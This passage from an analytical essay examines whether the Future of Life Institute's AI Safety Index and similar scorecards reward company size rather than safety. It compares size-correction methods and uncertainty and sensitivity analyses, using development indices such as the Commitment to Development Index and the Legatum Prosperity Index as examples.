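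Whether companies keep their commitments is easier to observe. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the highest scores, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their systems approached dangerous limits. But a company can only weaken a pledge it has made, and Mistral had no safety framework to weaken. Counting broken pledges therefore favors companies that pledge nothing. If taken at face value, the count would make the index look worse than useless, much as the first COVID-19 figures did for preparedness.

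A fairer test would use a promise that many companies made in the same words, such as the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework. Twelve companies had kept it when SaferAI rated them, and several others had not. Using this commitment to test the AI Safety Index would be circular, because the Index's reviewers already grade companies on their frameworks. The commitment would work better as an outcome to check against a rating based only on tests of models.

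Independent tests of safeguards avoid most of these problems, since the tester gathers the evidence. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that safeguards against dangerous misuse were far stronger on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models than on Google's and xAI's, and that xAI's were the weakest. The AI Safety Index ranks the four companies in an order consistent with these results: Anthropic (C+), OpenAI (C), Google DeepMind (C) and xAI (F). FAR.AI published its results after the Index's grades came out, so the results could not have influenced the reviewers.

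The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. Two of the 24 possible orders of four companies would fit the test results, so a random ranking would match them about 8% of the time. Ranking the companies by the capability of their best models would also match. Ranking them by computing power would not, because Google DeepMind uses more than Anthropic, but that is a single discrepancy. Google DeepMind's grade is also close to OpenAI's and far above xAI's, while its safeguards performed more like xAI's.

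Another set of tests fits the grades less well. In July 2026, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), from F5, which sells security products, gave one of Alibaba's models 81.1 for resisting attacks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78.5. The AI Safety Index gives OpenAI more than two and a half times Alibaba Cloud's score. Anthropic led both rankings. F5's scores can change quickly (GPT-5.5 had scored 65.4 before the July update), so the order of Alibaba and OpenAI may not last. Still, checking a rating against an outcome that covers four American companies can make the rating look more accurate than it is for other companies.

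Even with a good outcome measure, a useful score could easily fail to reach statistical significance, because there are only nine companies. With that many, a partial correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant. Suppose computing power had a correlation of 0.6 with good results on safeguard tests. The AI Safety Index, which has a correlation of 0.82 with computing power, would then need a correlation of about 0.82 with those results to show that it added anything to what computing power already predicts.

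Following the same companies over time partly avoids this problem, because each company is compared with itself. In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. In July 2026, Meta ranked fourth and xAI seventh. xAI had become part of a much larger company in the meantime, so its fall is hard to explain if the index mainly rewards the size of the parent. However, the institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on incidents and military use, which may have contributed to the fall. To use changes over time, a rater would have to recalculate both editions with the same indicators.

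### One standard for everyone, or a stricter one for some?

Outcomes can show whether a score measures safety, but not how much safety a rater should expect of each company. The AI Safety Index applies the same absolute standard to every company. A rater could instead expect more of larger developers, or of those with more capable models.

One reason to hold all developers to a single standard is that attackers can choose which model to use. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the weakest capable model largely determines how safe everyone is. It has proposed a minimum standard for all frontier models, consisting only of defences that some developers already use. A lower standard for small developers would leave attackers an easy alternative. A single standard also makes scores easier to read, since a C means the same thing for every company.

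The case for a stricter standard is that the same failure can do more damage at one company than at another. FAR.AI itself notes that the potential harm rises as models become more capable. Getting past the safeguards of a weak model may yield little more than a textbook would. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, says in a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the grades that companies have backed away from promises to release systems only with safety measures "appropriate for their capability levels". On this view, asking the developer of a modest chatbot for the same trials as the developer of a frontier model uses money that could be better spent.

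Capability is a better reason than size to hold a developer to a stricter standard. At the same failure rate, a developer with 100 times as many users as a small one will cause 100 times as much harm. But 100 small developers with that failure rate would cause as much harm between them if they shared the same users, and all of them would pass a standard that demanded a rate 100 times lower only from the large developer. Headcount and revenue are even worse guides than user numbers, because a small team can release a dangerous model.

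Stricter standards for large companies would also lower their scores, which would weaken the correlation between score and size. This could appear to fix size bias even if the indicators still rewarded paperwork. A rater who sets stricter standards for large companies should disclose this and also publish each company's results against the common standard.

Much of the disagreement disappears if a scorecard requires every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate for what its model can do. The maker of a weak model could do this with a cheap test showing that the model is no help with weapons or cyberattacks. A 200-person company with a frontier model would need the same expensive evidence as Google, and might fail to produce it for lack of money. Its low score would then reflect its size, but this would not be size bias, because a developer's lack of money does not make its untested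 model any less dangerous.

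## How can size be removed from a score, and what does each method cost?

A rater can use six main methods to correct a scorecard that rewards size without rewarding safety. Three of them, ratios, regression and size groups, adjust for size after the rater has measured something that grows with it. The other three, measuring gaps, scoring fixed practices and restricting the evidence, change what the rater measures so that size matters less from the start. Each method removes some information about safety along with the bias.

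### Ratios

The simplest correction is to divide an indicator by a measure of size. A company with 200 safety staff among 10,000 employees has a ratio of 2%, while one with 10 among 200 has 5%.

Country rankings routinely use ratios. The Commitment to Development Index rates 38 countries on how much their policies help poorer ones. Wickstead and Mitchell (2025) explain in *The Commitment to Development Index* that the index usually adjusts for a country's size, because nobody can expect Denmark to give as much aid as Japan, whose economy is 25 times larger. The United States gives more aid than any other country, but Devex's *Index reveals global challenges' impact on the development landscape* reported that it came 26th in an earlier edition, partly because it gives little relative to its economy.

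A ratio removes the effect of size only if what it counts normally grows in proportion to size, and the number of safety staff probably doesn't. Suppose every developer needs eight people to run a basic set of tests, plus one more for every hundred employees. A 200-person company then needs 10 safety staff, or 5% of its workforce, and a 10,000-person company needs 108, or 1.1%. If both hire exactly as many as they need, the ratio makes the smaller company look more than four times as committed.

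Very small teams benefit most. A 20-person start-up with one safety researcher also scores 5%, and a company of 10,000 would need 500 researchers to match it. Small economies benefit in the same way. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), a ranking by the UN's intellectual property agency, scales indicators such as venture capital deals by the size of the economy. According to WIPO's *GII 2025 results* (2025), Senegal ranks 89th overall but 10th for the value of its unicorns (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion) relative to GDP. One or two successful companies could produce this result in an economy of that size.

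Ratios can also create correlations between unrelated indicators. Suppose a rater divides both the number of safety papers and the number of outside testers by headcount. The log of each ratio is the log of the count minus the log of headcount. If the logs of papers, testers and headcount are uncorrelated and have equal variance, headcount contributes half the variance of each log ratio. The two log ratios then have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and -0.71 with log headcount. The rater may treat high scores on both ratios as independent evidence that a company is careful, when both are high largely because the company is small.

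The score also depends on the denominator. If only 4,000 of the large company's 10,000 employees work on AI, its 200 safety staff are 2% of the company but 5% of the AI division, the same percentage as at the small company. Taking the logarithm of the count avoids choosing a denominator, but it ranks the companies in the same order as the raw count.

### Scoring against what size predicts

A rater can also adjust scores for size as McGillivray adjusted well-being for income, by fitting a line to all the companies' scores and subtracting what it predicts:

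adjusted score = actual score − (a + b × size)

Here *a* and *b* are the intercept and slope of the best-fitting line, and size is often a logarithm.

The Commitment to Development Index applies this method to income per person. On development finance, South Africa's standardised score was -0.22, but the line predicted -0.87 for a country with its income, so its adjusted score was +0.65. Switzerland scored higher, at 0.64, but the line predicted 1.48, so its adjusted score was -0.84. The Center for Global Development, the think tank that publishes the index, added the adjusted scores when it extended the ranking to countries with incomes as different as India's (about $7,700 per person) and Norway's (more than $60,000).

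The think tank shows unadjusted scores by default and adjusted scores as an option. The German aid organisation Welthungerhilfe reported that Sweden, Germany and Norway led the 2025 ranking, while Germany, Portugal and Sweden led the version adjusted for income.

WIPO takes a more cautious approach in its Global Innovation Index. It doesn't adjust the main ranking for how rich a country is, but it separately labels economies that innovate more or less than their level of development would predict. In 2025, 17 of the 139 economies were above expectation, 38 were below, and the other 84 got neither label. Burundi was labeled an overperformer despite ranking 127th, and Saudi Arabia an underperformer despite ranking 46th. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) lists 21 overperformers, led by India and Viet Nam for the sixteenth year. By using labels, WIPO claims much less than it would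 with an exact adjusted rank, and readers can still see from the main ranking that Burundi innovates far less than Saudi Arabia.

Nine AI companies are too few for even this approach to work well, because the line itself would be so uncertain. Take the earlier example of a large company that scores 80 and a small one that scores 60, where typical scores for companies of those sizes are 75 and 45. The 30-point difference between the typical scores is an estimate. If size and score have a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval around it depends on how many companies or countries the rater used to fit the line:

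| Number rated | Difference that size predicts | Small company's lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 to 50 points | -10 to +30 |
| 38 | 22 to 38 points | +2 to +18 |

With 38 companies, the adjustment puts the small one ahead throughout the interval. With nine, either company could come first.

Adjustments based on real figures are just as fragile. Epoch AI has estimated the computing power used by five of the labs in the AI Safety Index. The table shows those labs' safety scores adjusted for the logarithm of computing power, first with a line fitted to all five labs and then with a line fitted to the four labs other than xAI.

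| Company | Safety score | Adjusted, line fitted to all five | Adjusted, line fitted without xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | +0.82 | +0.71 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | -0.16 | -0.04 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | -0.28 | -0.22 |
| Meta | 1.32 | -0.24 | -0.45 |
| xAI | 0.65 | -0.15 | -0.65 |

xAI received an F, yet it comes second of the five when the line includes it and last when the line does not. It uses the least computing power by a wide margin, so its own low score pulls down the line that the rater then uses to judge it. A company at the edge of a small group can partly set its own standard in this way.

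Even a precisely fitted line would subtract whatever extra safety large companies buy. The adjustment may also fail to remove the bias. Dobrick and colleagues still found a size bias after Refinitiv said that it had minimised the effect of company size. EuroSafeAI's optional penalty for capability differs because users choose its strength instead of estimating it from the data.

### Comparison within size groups

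A rater can avoid fitting a line by sorting companies by size and ranking each one only against others in its group. The Global Innovation Index does something similar with income groups alongside its main ranking, and in 2026 Switzerland, China, India and Rwanda each led one of the four groups. WIPO also compares economies with their group's average on each of the index's seven pillars. In 2025, India and Viet Nam beat the average for lower middle-income economies on all seven. This comparison is more useful to a government than its place in the world ranking because it shows which of its weaknesses similar countries share.

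Applied to the AI Safety Index, the three market value groups used earlier give this result:

| Market value | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Google DeepMind (2.01) | Meta (1.32) | xAI (0.65) |
| Middle | Anthropic (2.66) | OpenAI (2.28) | Alibaba Cloud (0.87) |
| Low | Z.ai (0.88) | DeepSeek (0.47) | Mistral (0.33) |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have almost the same score, but Z.ai ranks first in its size group and Alibaba Cloud ranks last in its own. Z.ai could truthfully advertise itself as the safest AI company of its size despite its grade of D-. Ranking first in a group of three also means little, because a company chosen at random would do so a third of the time. The Global Innovation Index divides 139 economies into four groups, so its group leaders have beaten far more competitors.

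The boundaries also cause problems. If a rater separates companies with fewer than 1,000 employees from larger ones, hiring a few people can move a company from the top of one group to the bottom of the next. Companies within a group can still differ widely in size. Narrower groups would reduce that difference, but with nine companies, each group would soon contain only one.

### Gaps instead of levels

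A rater can measure the gap between two results for the same company, which cancels out anything that raises both equally. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests in English and 75% in Swahili, while another refuses 80% in both languages. The first model has the higher average, at 85%, but the second has no gap. A bigger budget that raised both of a model's results by ten points would not change its gap.

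The best-documented case is the measurement of gender equality. In 1995 the UNDP introduced the Gender-related Development Index, which uses the same three components as the Human Development Index. For each component, the index combines women's and men's results with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower of the two. When the numbers of women and men are equal, it is:

2 / (1/women's score + 1/men's score)

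In an invented rich country where women score 0.8 and men 1.0, the result is 0.89. In an invented poor country where both score 0.4, it is 0.40. Inequality lowers the rich country's result only about 1% below its average of 0.90, so the poor country cannot come close to it by treating women and men equally.

The real index behaved similarly. *Engendering Human Development* (Stanton, 2007) found that Norway came first and Niger last, as on the Human Development Index. In 1999, the UNDP began taking the logarithm of women's and men's incomes before comparing them, which compresses differences at higher incomes. *Revisiting UNDP's GDI and GEM* (Dijkstra, 2002) showed that this change gave rich countries a smaller penalty for the same inequality. In Ecuador, where average income was about $3,000, women received 19% of all income, which lowered the country's income component by 11%. A hypothetical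 country with the same division of income but an average of $20,000 would lose only 6%.

The UNDP's other index from 1995, the Gender Empowerment Measure, had a similar fault. It combined women's shares of parliamentary seats and senior jobs with income per person. Dijkstra (2006), in *Towards a Fresh Start in Measuring Gender Equality*, called it "an odd combination" of relative empowerment and absolute income.

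The development index is reasonable if it is read as Stanton describes it, as a measure of human development with a penalty for inequality. On that reading, Norway deserves to come first. The index becomes misleading when people use it to compare how equally countries treat women. AI scorecards can mislead in the same way if they combine how much safety work a company does with how much it does relative to its means, then present the result as a measure of care.

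Dijkstra and Hanmer (2000), in *Measuring Socio-Economic GENDER Inequality*, built an alternative from the same indicators, called the Relative Status of Women index. It averages three ratios:

index = ⅓ × (women's education / men's education + women's life expectancy / men's life expectancy + women's income / men's income)

The education and life expectancy figures are index values, and the life expectancy values allow for women living five years longer. A score of 1 means equality on average, and a lower score means that women are worse off. The ranking of 137 countries changed dramatically:

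| Country | Rank on the UNDP's index | Rank on the relative index |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 26 |
| Spain | 12 | 71 |
| United Arab Emirates | 39 | 99 |
| Estonia | 46 | 1 |
| Vietnam | 91 | 13 |
| Pakistan | 107 | 135 |
| Tanzania | 111 | 37 |
| Haiti | 112 | 45 |
| Madagascar | 114 | 63 |

The United Arab Emirates fell 60 places because women earned only about 7% of the country's income, a low share that its general prosperity had hidden. Being poor did not guarantee a better rank, as Pakistan shows. The logarithm of GDP per person explained only about 21% of the variation in the relative index. The remaining link with wealth may be real, since richer countries may treat women more equally.

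The main objection to Dijkstra and Hanmer's index is that a country can score well when women and men are equally badly off. Haiti ranked one place above the Netherlands, although Haitians of both sexes were far poorer and died much younger. A country can even rise in the ranking because men's lives get worse. Russia came third partly because its men died early, at about 62 on average, while women lived to about 74. If Russian men had lived seven years longer, their life expectancy would have been in line with women's after the five-year allowance. Russia's index would then have fallen from 0.97 to about 0.91, and its rank to about 16th. Dijkstra and Hanmer acknowledge the problem and recommend using their index alongside absolute measures of well-being.

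Their index also depends heavily on its weakest data. The income ratio varies more between countries than the other two ratios, so it has the most influence on the ranking. But the UNDP had wage data by sex for only 55 countries, and assumed that women earned 75% as much as men in the other 130. A gap measure needs two reliable results instead of one, and even one is often unavailable for AI companies.

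The objection about low levels applies especially to AI scorecards. A model that refuses no harmful requests in any language has no gap between languages. A company that has broken a promise can close the gap between its promises and its conduct by withdrawing it. Stelling and colleagues describe how xAI's draft safety framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the limits on cyberattack capabilities in July 2025, and the final framework, released in August, left the limits out. Omitting them would have improved xAI's score on a measure of broken promises. A rater can prevent this by publishing the level next to the gap, or by giving credit for a small gap only above a minimum level.

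### Fixed practices that any company can meet

A rater can also score only practices that companies of any size can afford, marking each as met or not met and giving no extra credit for doing it on a larger scale. The rater might choose five: publishing a whistleblowing policy, publishing the model's standing instructions, naming a person responsible for safety, stating when the company would stop a release, and giving outsiders a way to report dangerous flaws. A 200-person company that does four of these scores 80%, and a 10,000-person company that does two scores 40%.

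The Commitment to Development Index includes several indicators of this kind. Wickstead and Mitchell point out that Switzerland cannot import as much from developing countries as the United States does, but its trade barriers could be just as low. The index also gives credit for joining international treaties, which a small country can do as easily as a large one. The United States loses marks because its Congress is slow to ratify them.

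SaferAI's results suggest that size matters little for some practices. Only Anthropic's framework describes in detail something close to a dedicated executive risk officer, and it scored 75% on this practice. Cohere, one of the smaller companies rated, scored 25% for mentioning a related role, the same score as Microsoft. Most of the twelve companies scored zero.

A rater can find practices that companies can realistically adopt by looking at what their competitors already do. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. It would score 75% on risk governance, where the median company scored 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis, so a rater would find more of these practices in governance. Some of the best examples come from well-funded labs, so a small company may not be able to afford them all.

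A checklist cannot show whether a company does something well. Stelling and colleagues note that a company could satisfy their criteria by setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities too high to catch them in time, or by hiring an auditor who lacks the expertise to find anything. A more precise standard helps, such as one requiring that the auditor can publish its findings without the company's approval. But each extra condition makes the standard more expensive to meet, so the score again partly reflects the company's size.

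The method also does not distinguish well between companies. Five yes-or-no items allow only six possible scores, so at least two of nine companies must tie, and once every company meets all five items, they all get the same score. That result is a success if the rater wants to spread good practice, but it doesn't help buyers who want to know which company is safest.

A more serious drawback is that a list limited to affordable items has to leave out trials of whether a model helps people make weapons, because they are expensive. A company could then score 100% without ever checking whether its model is dangerous.

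### Restricting the evidence

The last method keeps the same questions but limits where the rater looks for answers. Suppose a large company and a small one follow the same 20 safety practices, and each document they publish has a 20% chance of mentioning any given practice. The large company publishes 20 documents and the small one publishes three.

| Evidence the rater reads | Practices credited to large company | Practices credited to small company |
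|---|---|---|
| Everything published | About 20 | About 10 |
| One document from each | 4 | 4 |

Reading one document from each company removes the large company's advantage, but the rater misses four fifths of what each company does. A real safety framework would cover more than a randomly chosen document, so the rater would miss less.

SaferAI restricted its evidence in this way when it stopped counting research papers and model cards, the reports that companies publish with their models. It did so partly because counting them gave larger companies an advantage. Stelling and colleagues add that model cards vary in detail, even within one company, and that they record what a company did once, while a framework commits it to future action.

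Some companies lost credit because of that distinction. Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers search for harms that nobody has specified in advance. SaferAI does not count that work unless Anthropic's current framework mentions the practice, because Anthropic may have stopped doing it. This is fair as a test of commitments, but a company that still does the work without mentioning it in its framework gets no more credit for it than a company that never did it.

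The restriction also hides broken promises. xAI's framework commits the company to sharing the results of its safety tests, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card.

The choice of evidence may strongly affect how companies compare. AILabWatch, which considers a wider range of evidence than SaferAI, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI scores them almost equally. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes how its models could cause a catastrophe in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The two ratings also use different criteria, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference.

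Limiting the number of documents reduces the reward for publishing a lot, but it does not remove every link with size. SaferAI's scores still tend to rise with labs' computing power, possibly because a lab with more specialists writes a better framework.

### Which method suits which indicator

Correcting individual indicators for size works better than correcting the overall score. Dividing an overall safety grade by headcount would penalise a large company for having only one whistleblowing policy, when one is all it needs. But counts of safety staff and incidents are hard to interpret without knowing how many employees or users a company has.

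Some indicators should keep their link with size, such as whether a developer has adequately tested a model that might help someone build a weapon. For the rest, the best method depends on what the indicator measures:

| Method | Indicators it suits | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | Amounts that should grow with size | Incidents per million users | Favours tiny teams where some costs are fixed |
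| Score against what size predicts | Numerical scores for dozens of companies, where evidence shows that the effect of size is bias | Length of safety documentation across 50 developers | Subtracts any real safety that size brings, and is unreliable for nine companies |
| Comparison within size groups | Results that companies want to compare with their peers' | Spending on outside testing | Can make a poor score look good, and depends on the boundaries |
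| Gap | Pairs of results that size raises equally | Refusal rates in two languages | Rewards companies that do equally badly on both |
| Fixed practice | Policies that cost little at any size | Whistleblowing policy | Ignores quality and leaves out expensive tests |
| Restricted evidence | Commitments that every company should publish in the same form | Safety framework | Misses unwritten practices and broken promises |

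## How can a rater test whether a ranking depends on its own choices?

Correcting for size adds more choices to a scorecard that already depends on many. A rater must choose indicators, a rule for missing data, a normalisation method, weights and an aggregation rule, and another careful rater could decide differently at each step. Uncertainty analysis recalculates the scores under many reasonable combinations of these choices to see how much the ranks vary. Sensitivity analysis then finds which choices cause the variation. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed using both while developers are still building an index, and the OECD handbook sets out the procedure in detail.

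### Recalculating the ranking many times

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every debatable choice and the reasonable options for each, such as an arithmetic or a geometric mean.
2. Draw one option at random for every choice. Together, these options make one complete way of calculating the score.
3. Recalculate everyone's rank and store the result.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, then report each company's median rank and the range that contains the middle 90% of its ranks.

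The rater should vary all the choices together because the effect of one can depend on another. Changing each choice while keeping the others fixed would miss these combined effects.

The OECD tried this on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations rating of how well countries create and use technology. For 23 countries, it varied the normalisation method, the weighting scheme and the aggregation rule, and left out either one indicator or none. Some of the weighting schemes rely on experts, so each run also drew one of 20 experts at random and used that person's weights. For each run, the OECD calculated how far the average country had moved from its published rank:

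average shift = (|r₁ − p₁| + |r₂ − p₂| + … + |rₙ − pₙ|) / n

Here r is a country's recalculated rank, p is its published rank and n is the number of countries. The average shift was almost three places across all runs, and as high as nine in some. Countries in the middle of the table moved most. The OECD concluded that the index would not be a robust measure if the tested options reflected how far experts disagree.

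The ranking became much more stable when the OECD used an arithmetic mean in every run. Raters should therefore decide, before they see which companies would benefit, whether strength in one domain may offset weakness in another.

The same runs can show how often one country outranks another. *State-of-the-Art Report on Current Methodologies and Practices for Composite Indicator Development* (Saisana and Tarantola, 2002) recalculated the technology index with 2,000 random sets of weights. Sweden outranked Norway in every run, and Korea outranked Norway in more than 80% of them. Sweden and the United States each outranked the other in about half the runs, so the data did not support placing either one higher. Norway came fourth with equal weights, but its median score put it seventh.

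### Finding which choice causes the spread

Sensitivity analysis gives each choice two numbers. The first-order index measures the effect a choice has by itself:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result being studied, such as one company's rank, and X is one of the rater's choices. E[Y | X] is the average result across all the runs that use the same option for that choice. The formula is the same correlation ratio as before, but here it measures the influence of a choice instead of the influence of an indicator.

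The total index also includes the effects a choice has in combination with others:

S_T = E[Var(Y | every choice except X)] / Var(Y)

To calculate it, the rater holds all the other choices fixed, measures how much the result varies with X, and averages this over every combination of the other choices.

An invented company with one missing document shows the difference. The table gives its rank among nine companies under two choices.

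| | Blanks count as zero | Blanks are left out |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5th | 5th |
| Geometric mean | 9th | 5th |

The company comes last only when the rater combines a geometric mean with zeros for blanks, because a single zero then makes its score zero. Across all runs, its rank has an average of 6 and a variance of 3. It averages 5 in the runs that use an arithmetic mean and 7 in the runs that use a geometric mean. The variance of those two averages is 1, out of a total variance of 3, so the first-order index for the aggregation rule is 1/3.

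For the total index, the rater calculates the variance that changing the aggregation rule produces within each column. It is 4 in the first column and 0 in the second, for an average of 2 and a total index of 2/3. The rule for blanks has the same two indices. The difference between 1/3 and 2/3 is the interaction, which is large because the two choices hurt the company only in combination.

When the choices are independent, the first-order indices add up to at most 1 and the total indices to at least 1. These are the OECD's results for the average shift in the technology index:

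| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Which indicator to leave out, if any | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Which expert's weights to use | 0.068 | 0.402 |
| Weighting scheme | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Normalisation method | 0.000 | 0.008 |

The choice of expert matters more than its small first-order index suggests. Its total index is six times as large, partly because the expert makes a difference only under some weighting schemes. The "benefit of the doubt" scheme, for example, doesn't use expert weights.

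Disagreement over the choice with the highest first-order index is the most worth resolving, because settling it would reduce the spread most. If a choice's total index is near zero, as it is for normalisation here, the rater can pick any of the options without affecting the result much.

### An audit of the Legatum Prosperity Index

Erlikhman and Erlikhman, in *How Robust Are the Legatum Prosperity Index Rankings?*, applied both methods to the 2023 edition of the index, which rates 167 countries by averaging twelve equally weighted "pillars", such as health, education and personal freedom. They first recalculated the ranking from the published pillar scores and matched every country's official rank. This check let them tell whether later changes came from new weights or from a mistake in their reconstruction.

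They then drew 10,000 sets of weights in each of three ways:

| How they drew the weights | Average shift (places) | Median rank correlation with official ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 0.97 | 0.9995 |
| Each pillar counts 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 times | 2.93 | 0.997 |
| Any weights at all | 5.73 | 0.987 |

Even with a rank correlation of 0.987, the choice of weights can matter a lot for countries in the middle of the ranking, though it hardly matters for those at the extremes. With any weights allowed, Denmark, officially 1st, stayed between 1st and 3rd in the middle 90% of runs, and South Sudan, officially last, stayed between 164th and 167th. But Turkmenistan, officially 107th, ranged from 82nd to 137th. The median range was 22 places wide overall and 37 for countries ranked 68th to 100th, so a reader can't conclude much from one country being 80th and another 95th.

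The width of these ranges depends on how freely the weights may vary, which is also a choice. Few index designers would let one pillar count for nearly everything, so Erlikhman and Erlikhman recommend the middle row to readers who find the last row too permissive. A rater could publish both rows so that readers don't have to rely on a single definition of "reasonable".

The sensitivity analysis varied the normalisation method, the aggregation rule and the twelve weights in 16,384 runs. The weight on personal freedom had the highest total index (0.23), followed by the weight on the natural environment (0.15). The aggregation rule had a total index of 0.09. Normalisation had a first-order index of only 0.02 but a total index of 0.07, so testing it with the weights held fixed would have missed most of its effect.

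The less closely a pillar was related to the overall score, the more its weight tended to matter (a rank correlation of -0.76). This makes sense, because moving weight between two pillars that rank countries in the same order changes nothing. In a safety scorecard where most indicators rise with company size, the most influential weights will probably be those on the few indicators that don't.

Erlikhman and Erlikhman varied only the last step of the calculation, which turns pillar scores into the final score. They did not vary the choice of indicators or the treatment of missing data, so the true ranges are probably wider.

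### Comparing two companies without choosing weights

Some comparisons need no simulation. If one company scores at least as high as another in every domain, no choice of weights can reverse their order. The difference between their weighted averages is:

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ)

Here x and y are the two companies' domain scores. No weight or difference is negative, so the total can't be negative either. If the lower-ranked company is ahead in even one domain, giving that domain all the weight would reverse the order.

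Foster, McGillivray and Seth proved this in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indicators* and applied it to the Human Development Index. In the 2004 data, Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead of Sweden on health, education and income, so it would rank higher under any weights. Canada was ahead of Ireland on health, and shifting a little weight to health would put Canada ahead overall. Two equal gaps in a published table can therefore warrant very different levels of confidence.

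Foster and colleagues also measure how much a comparison can withstand:

robustness = D / (D + L)

D is the higher-ranked country's lead under the current weights, and L is the largest lead the other country has on any single component, or zero if it has none. If D / (D + L) is 1, no weights can reverse the order. For Ireland and Canada, the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.037) = 0.14, so the order cannot reverse as long as the weights move no more than 14% of the way towards putting everything on one component. For health, that limit is an increase in weight from 33% to about 43%.

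The basic comparison also works for letter grades because it depends only on which grade is higher. The rater doesn't have to decide whether the step from D to C is worth as much as the step from C to B.

### Rescoring the AI Safety Index

An outsider cannot reproduce the AI Safety Index as exactly as Erlikhman and Erlikhman reproduced the Legatum ranking, because the Future of Life Institute appears to round its published letter grades down. For example, it gave xAI an F for an overall score of 0.65, which is much closer to a D- (0.7) than to an F (0).

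Each letter is therefore better treated as a range. A C+ means at least 2.3 but less than 2.7, and an F means anything below 0.7. A company with a higher letter than another must also have a higher exact score, but either could be ahead if their letters are the same.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade than each of the other six companies in every domain. No choice of weights can therefore reverse the order of 18 of the 36 pairs of companies, including Google DeepMind's lead over Meta. Neither can switching to a geometric mean, or to any other rule under which a better domain score never lowers the total.

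In another 12 pairs, the company with the higher overall score matches or beats the other's letter in every domain, but the other company could still be ahead in a domain where the letters tie. OpenAI has higher letters than Google DeepMind in three domains and the same letters in Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Information Sharing. The institute reports that OpenAI leads on Risk Assessment, but Google DeepMind could be ahead by just under 0.3 in either Current Harms or Information Sharing. Even then, the robustness of OpenAI's lead would be about 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.30) = 0.47, so the domain where Google DeepMind was ahead would need about 56% of the weight to put it above OpenAI.

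Anthropic's first place is also strong but not certain. Its letter grades match or beat OpenAI's in every category. Both companies have a C+ in Risk Assessment, but OpenAI scores higher within that grade, by what must be less than 0.4. OpenAI could come first only if Risk Assessment had at least 57% of the weight, instead of its current 17%.

The other six pairs are more open:

- **Meta against Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.** Meta trails both only on Current Harms. That domain would need somewhere between 38% and 49% of the weight to put Z.ai above Meta.
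- **Z.ai against Alibaba Cloud.** Z.ai leads by only 0.01, and Alibaba Cloud matches or beats its letter in every domain. If Alibaba Cloud is half a grade point ahead on Governance & Accountability, raising that domain's weight from 16.7% to about 18.3% would reverse them.
- **xAI against Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.** xAI has higher letters on Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, but lower ones on Current Harms.

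If the Current Harms domain is removed, xAI may move above both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Subtracting each company's possible range in that domain from its published total leaves an average across the other domains of 0.64 to 0.78 for xAI, 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud. xAI would certainly move above both if its exact Current Harms score was below about 0.3, which is likely if most reviewers gave it an F in that domain.

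### Adding size to the test

A standard uncertainty analysis records only ranks. A rater worried about size bias should also record how strongly the scores correlate with company size in each run. This takes little extra work, because the rater already has the scores and only needs to add each company's size.

The published letter grades are enough for a small version of this test. Giving each letter the middle value of its range (2.5 for a C+, 0.35 for an F) reproduces all nine overall scores to within about 0.1. These values can be combined in 14 simple ways, by keeping all six domains or leaving one out, and by using either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. The top four companies keep their places in all 14. Leaving out Current Harms causes the largest change, moving xAI from seventh to fifth.

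The geometric mean makes little difference here because an F counts as 0.35. The six companies with an F for Existential Safety rank in the same order as they do with an arithmetic mean. If an F counted as zero, they would all tie with a score of zero.

The next table shows how strongly the ranking is linked to each lab's capability and to the computing power it uses across the 14 versions. The last row adds another version, which gives Current Harms half the weight.

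| Weights | Fourth to ninth place | Rank correlation with capability | Rank correlation with computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six equal domains | Meta, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Without Current Harms | Meta, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, then DeepSeek and Mistral tied | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Half the weight on Current Harms | Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral | 0.80 | 0.65 |

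Current Harms agrees least with the other domains, so its weight has the most effect on the ranking and on the ranking's link with company size. Personal freedom and the natural environment have the same role in the Legatum index.

Changing the weights can only partly weaken the link with computing power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the most computing power of the nine companies, and they score higher than the other six under any weights. Even if the other six ranked in the order that lowered the correlation most, it would still be about 0.45. To weaken it further, the institute would have to change what it measures within the domains.

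### What outsiders cannot test

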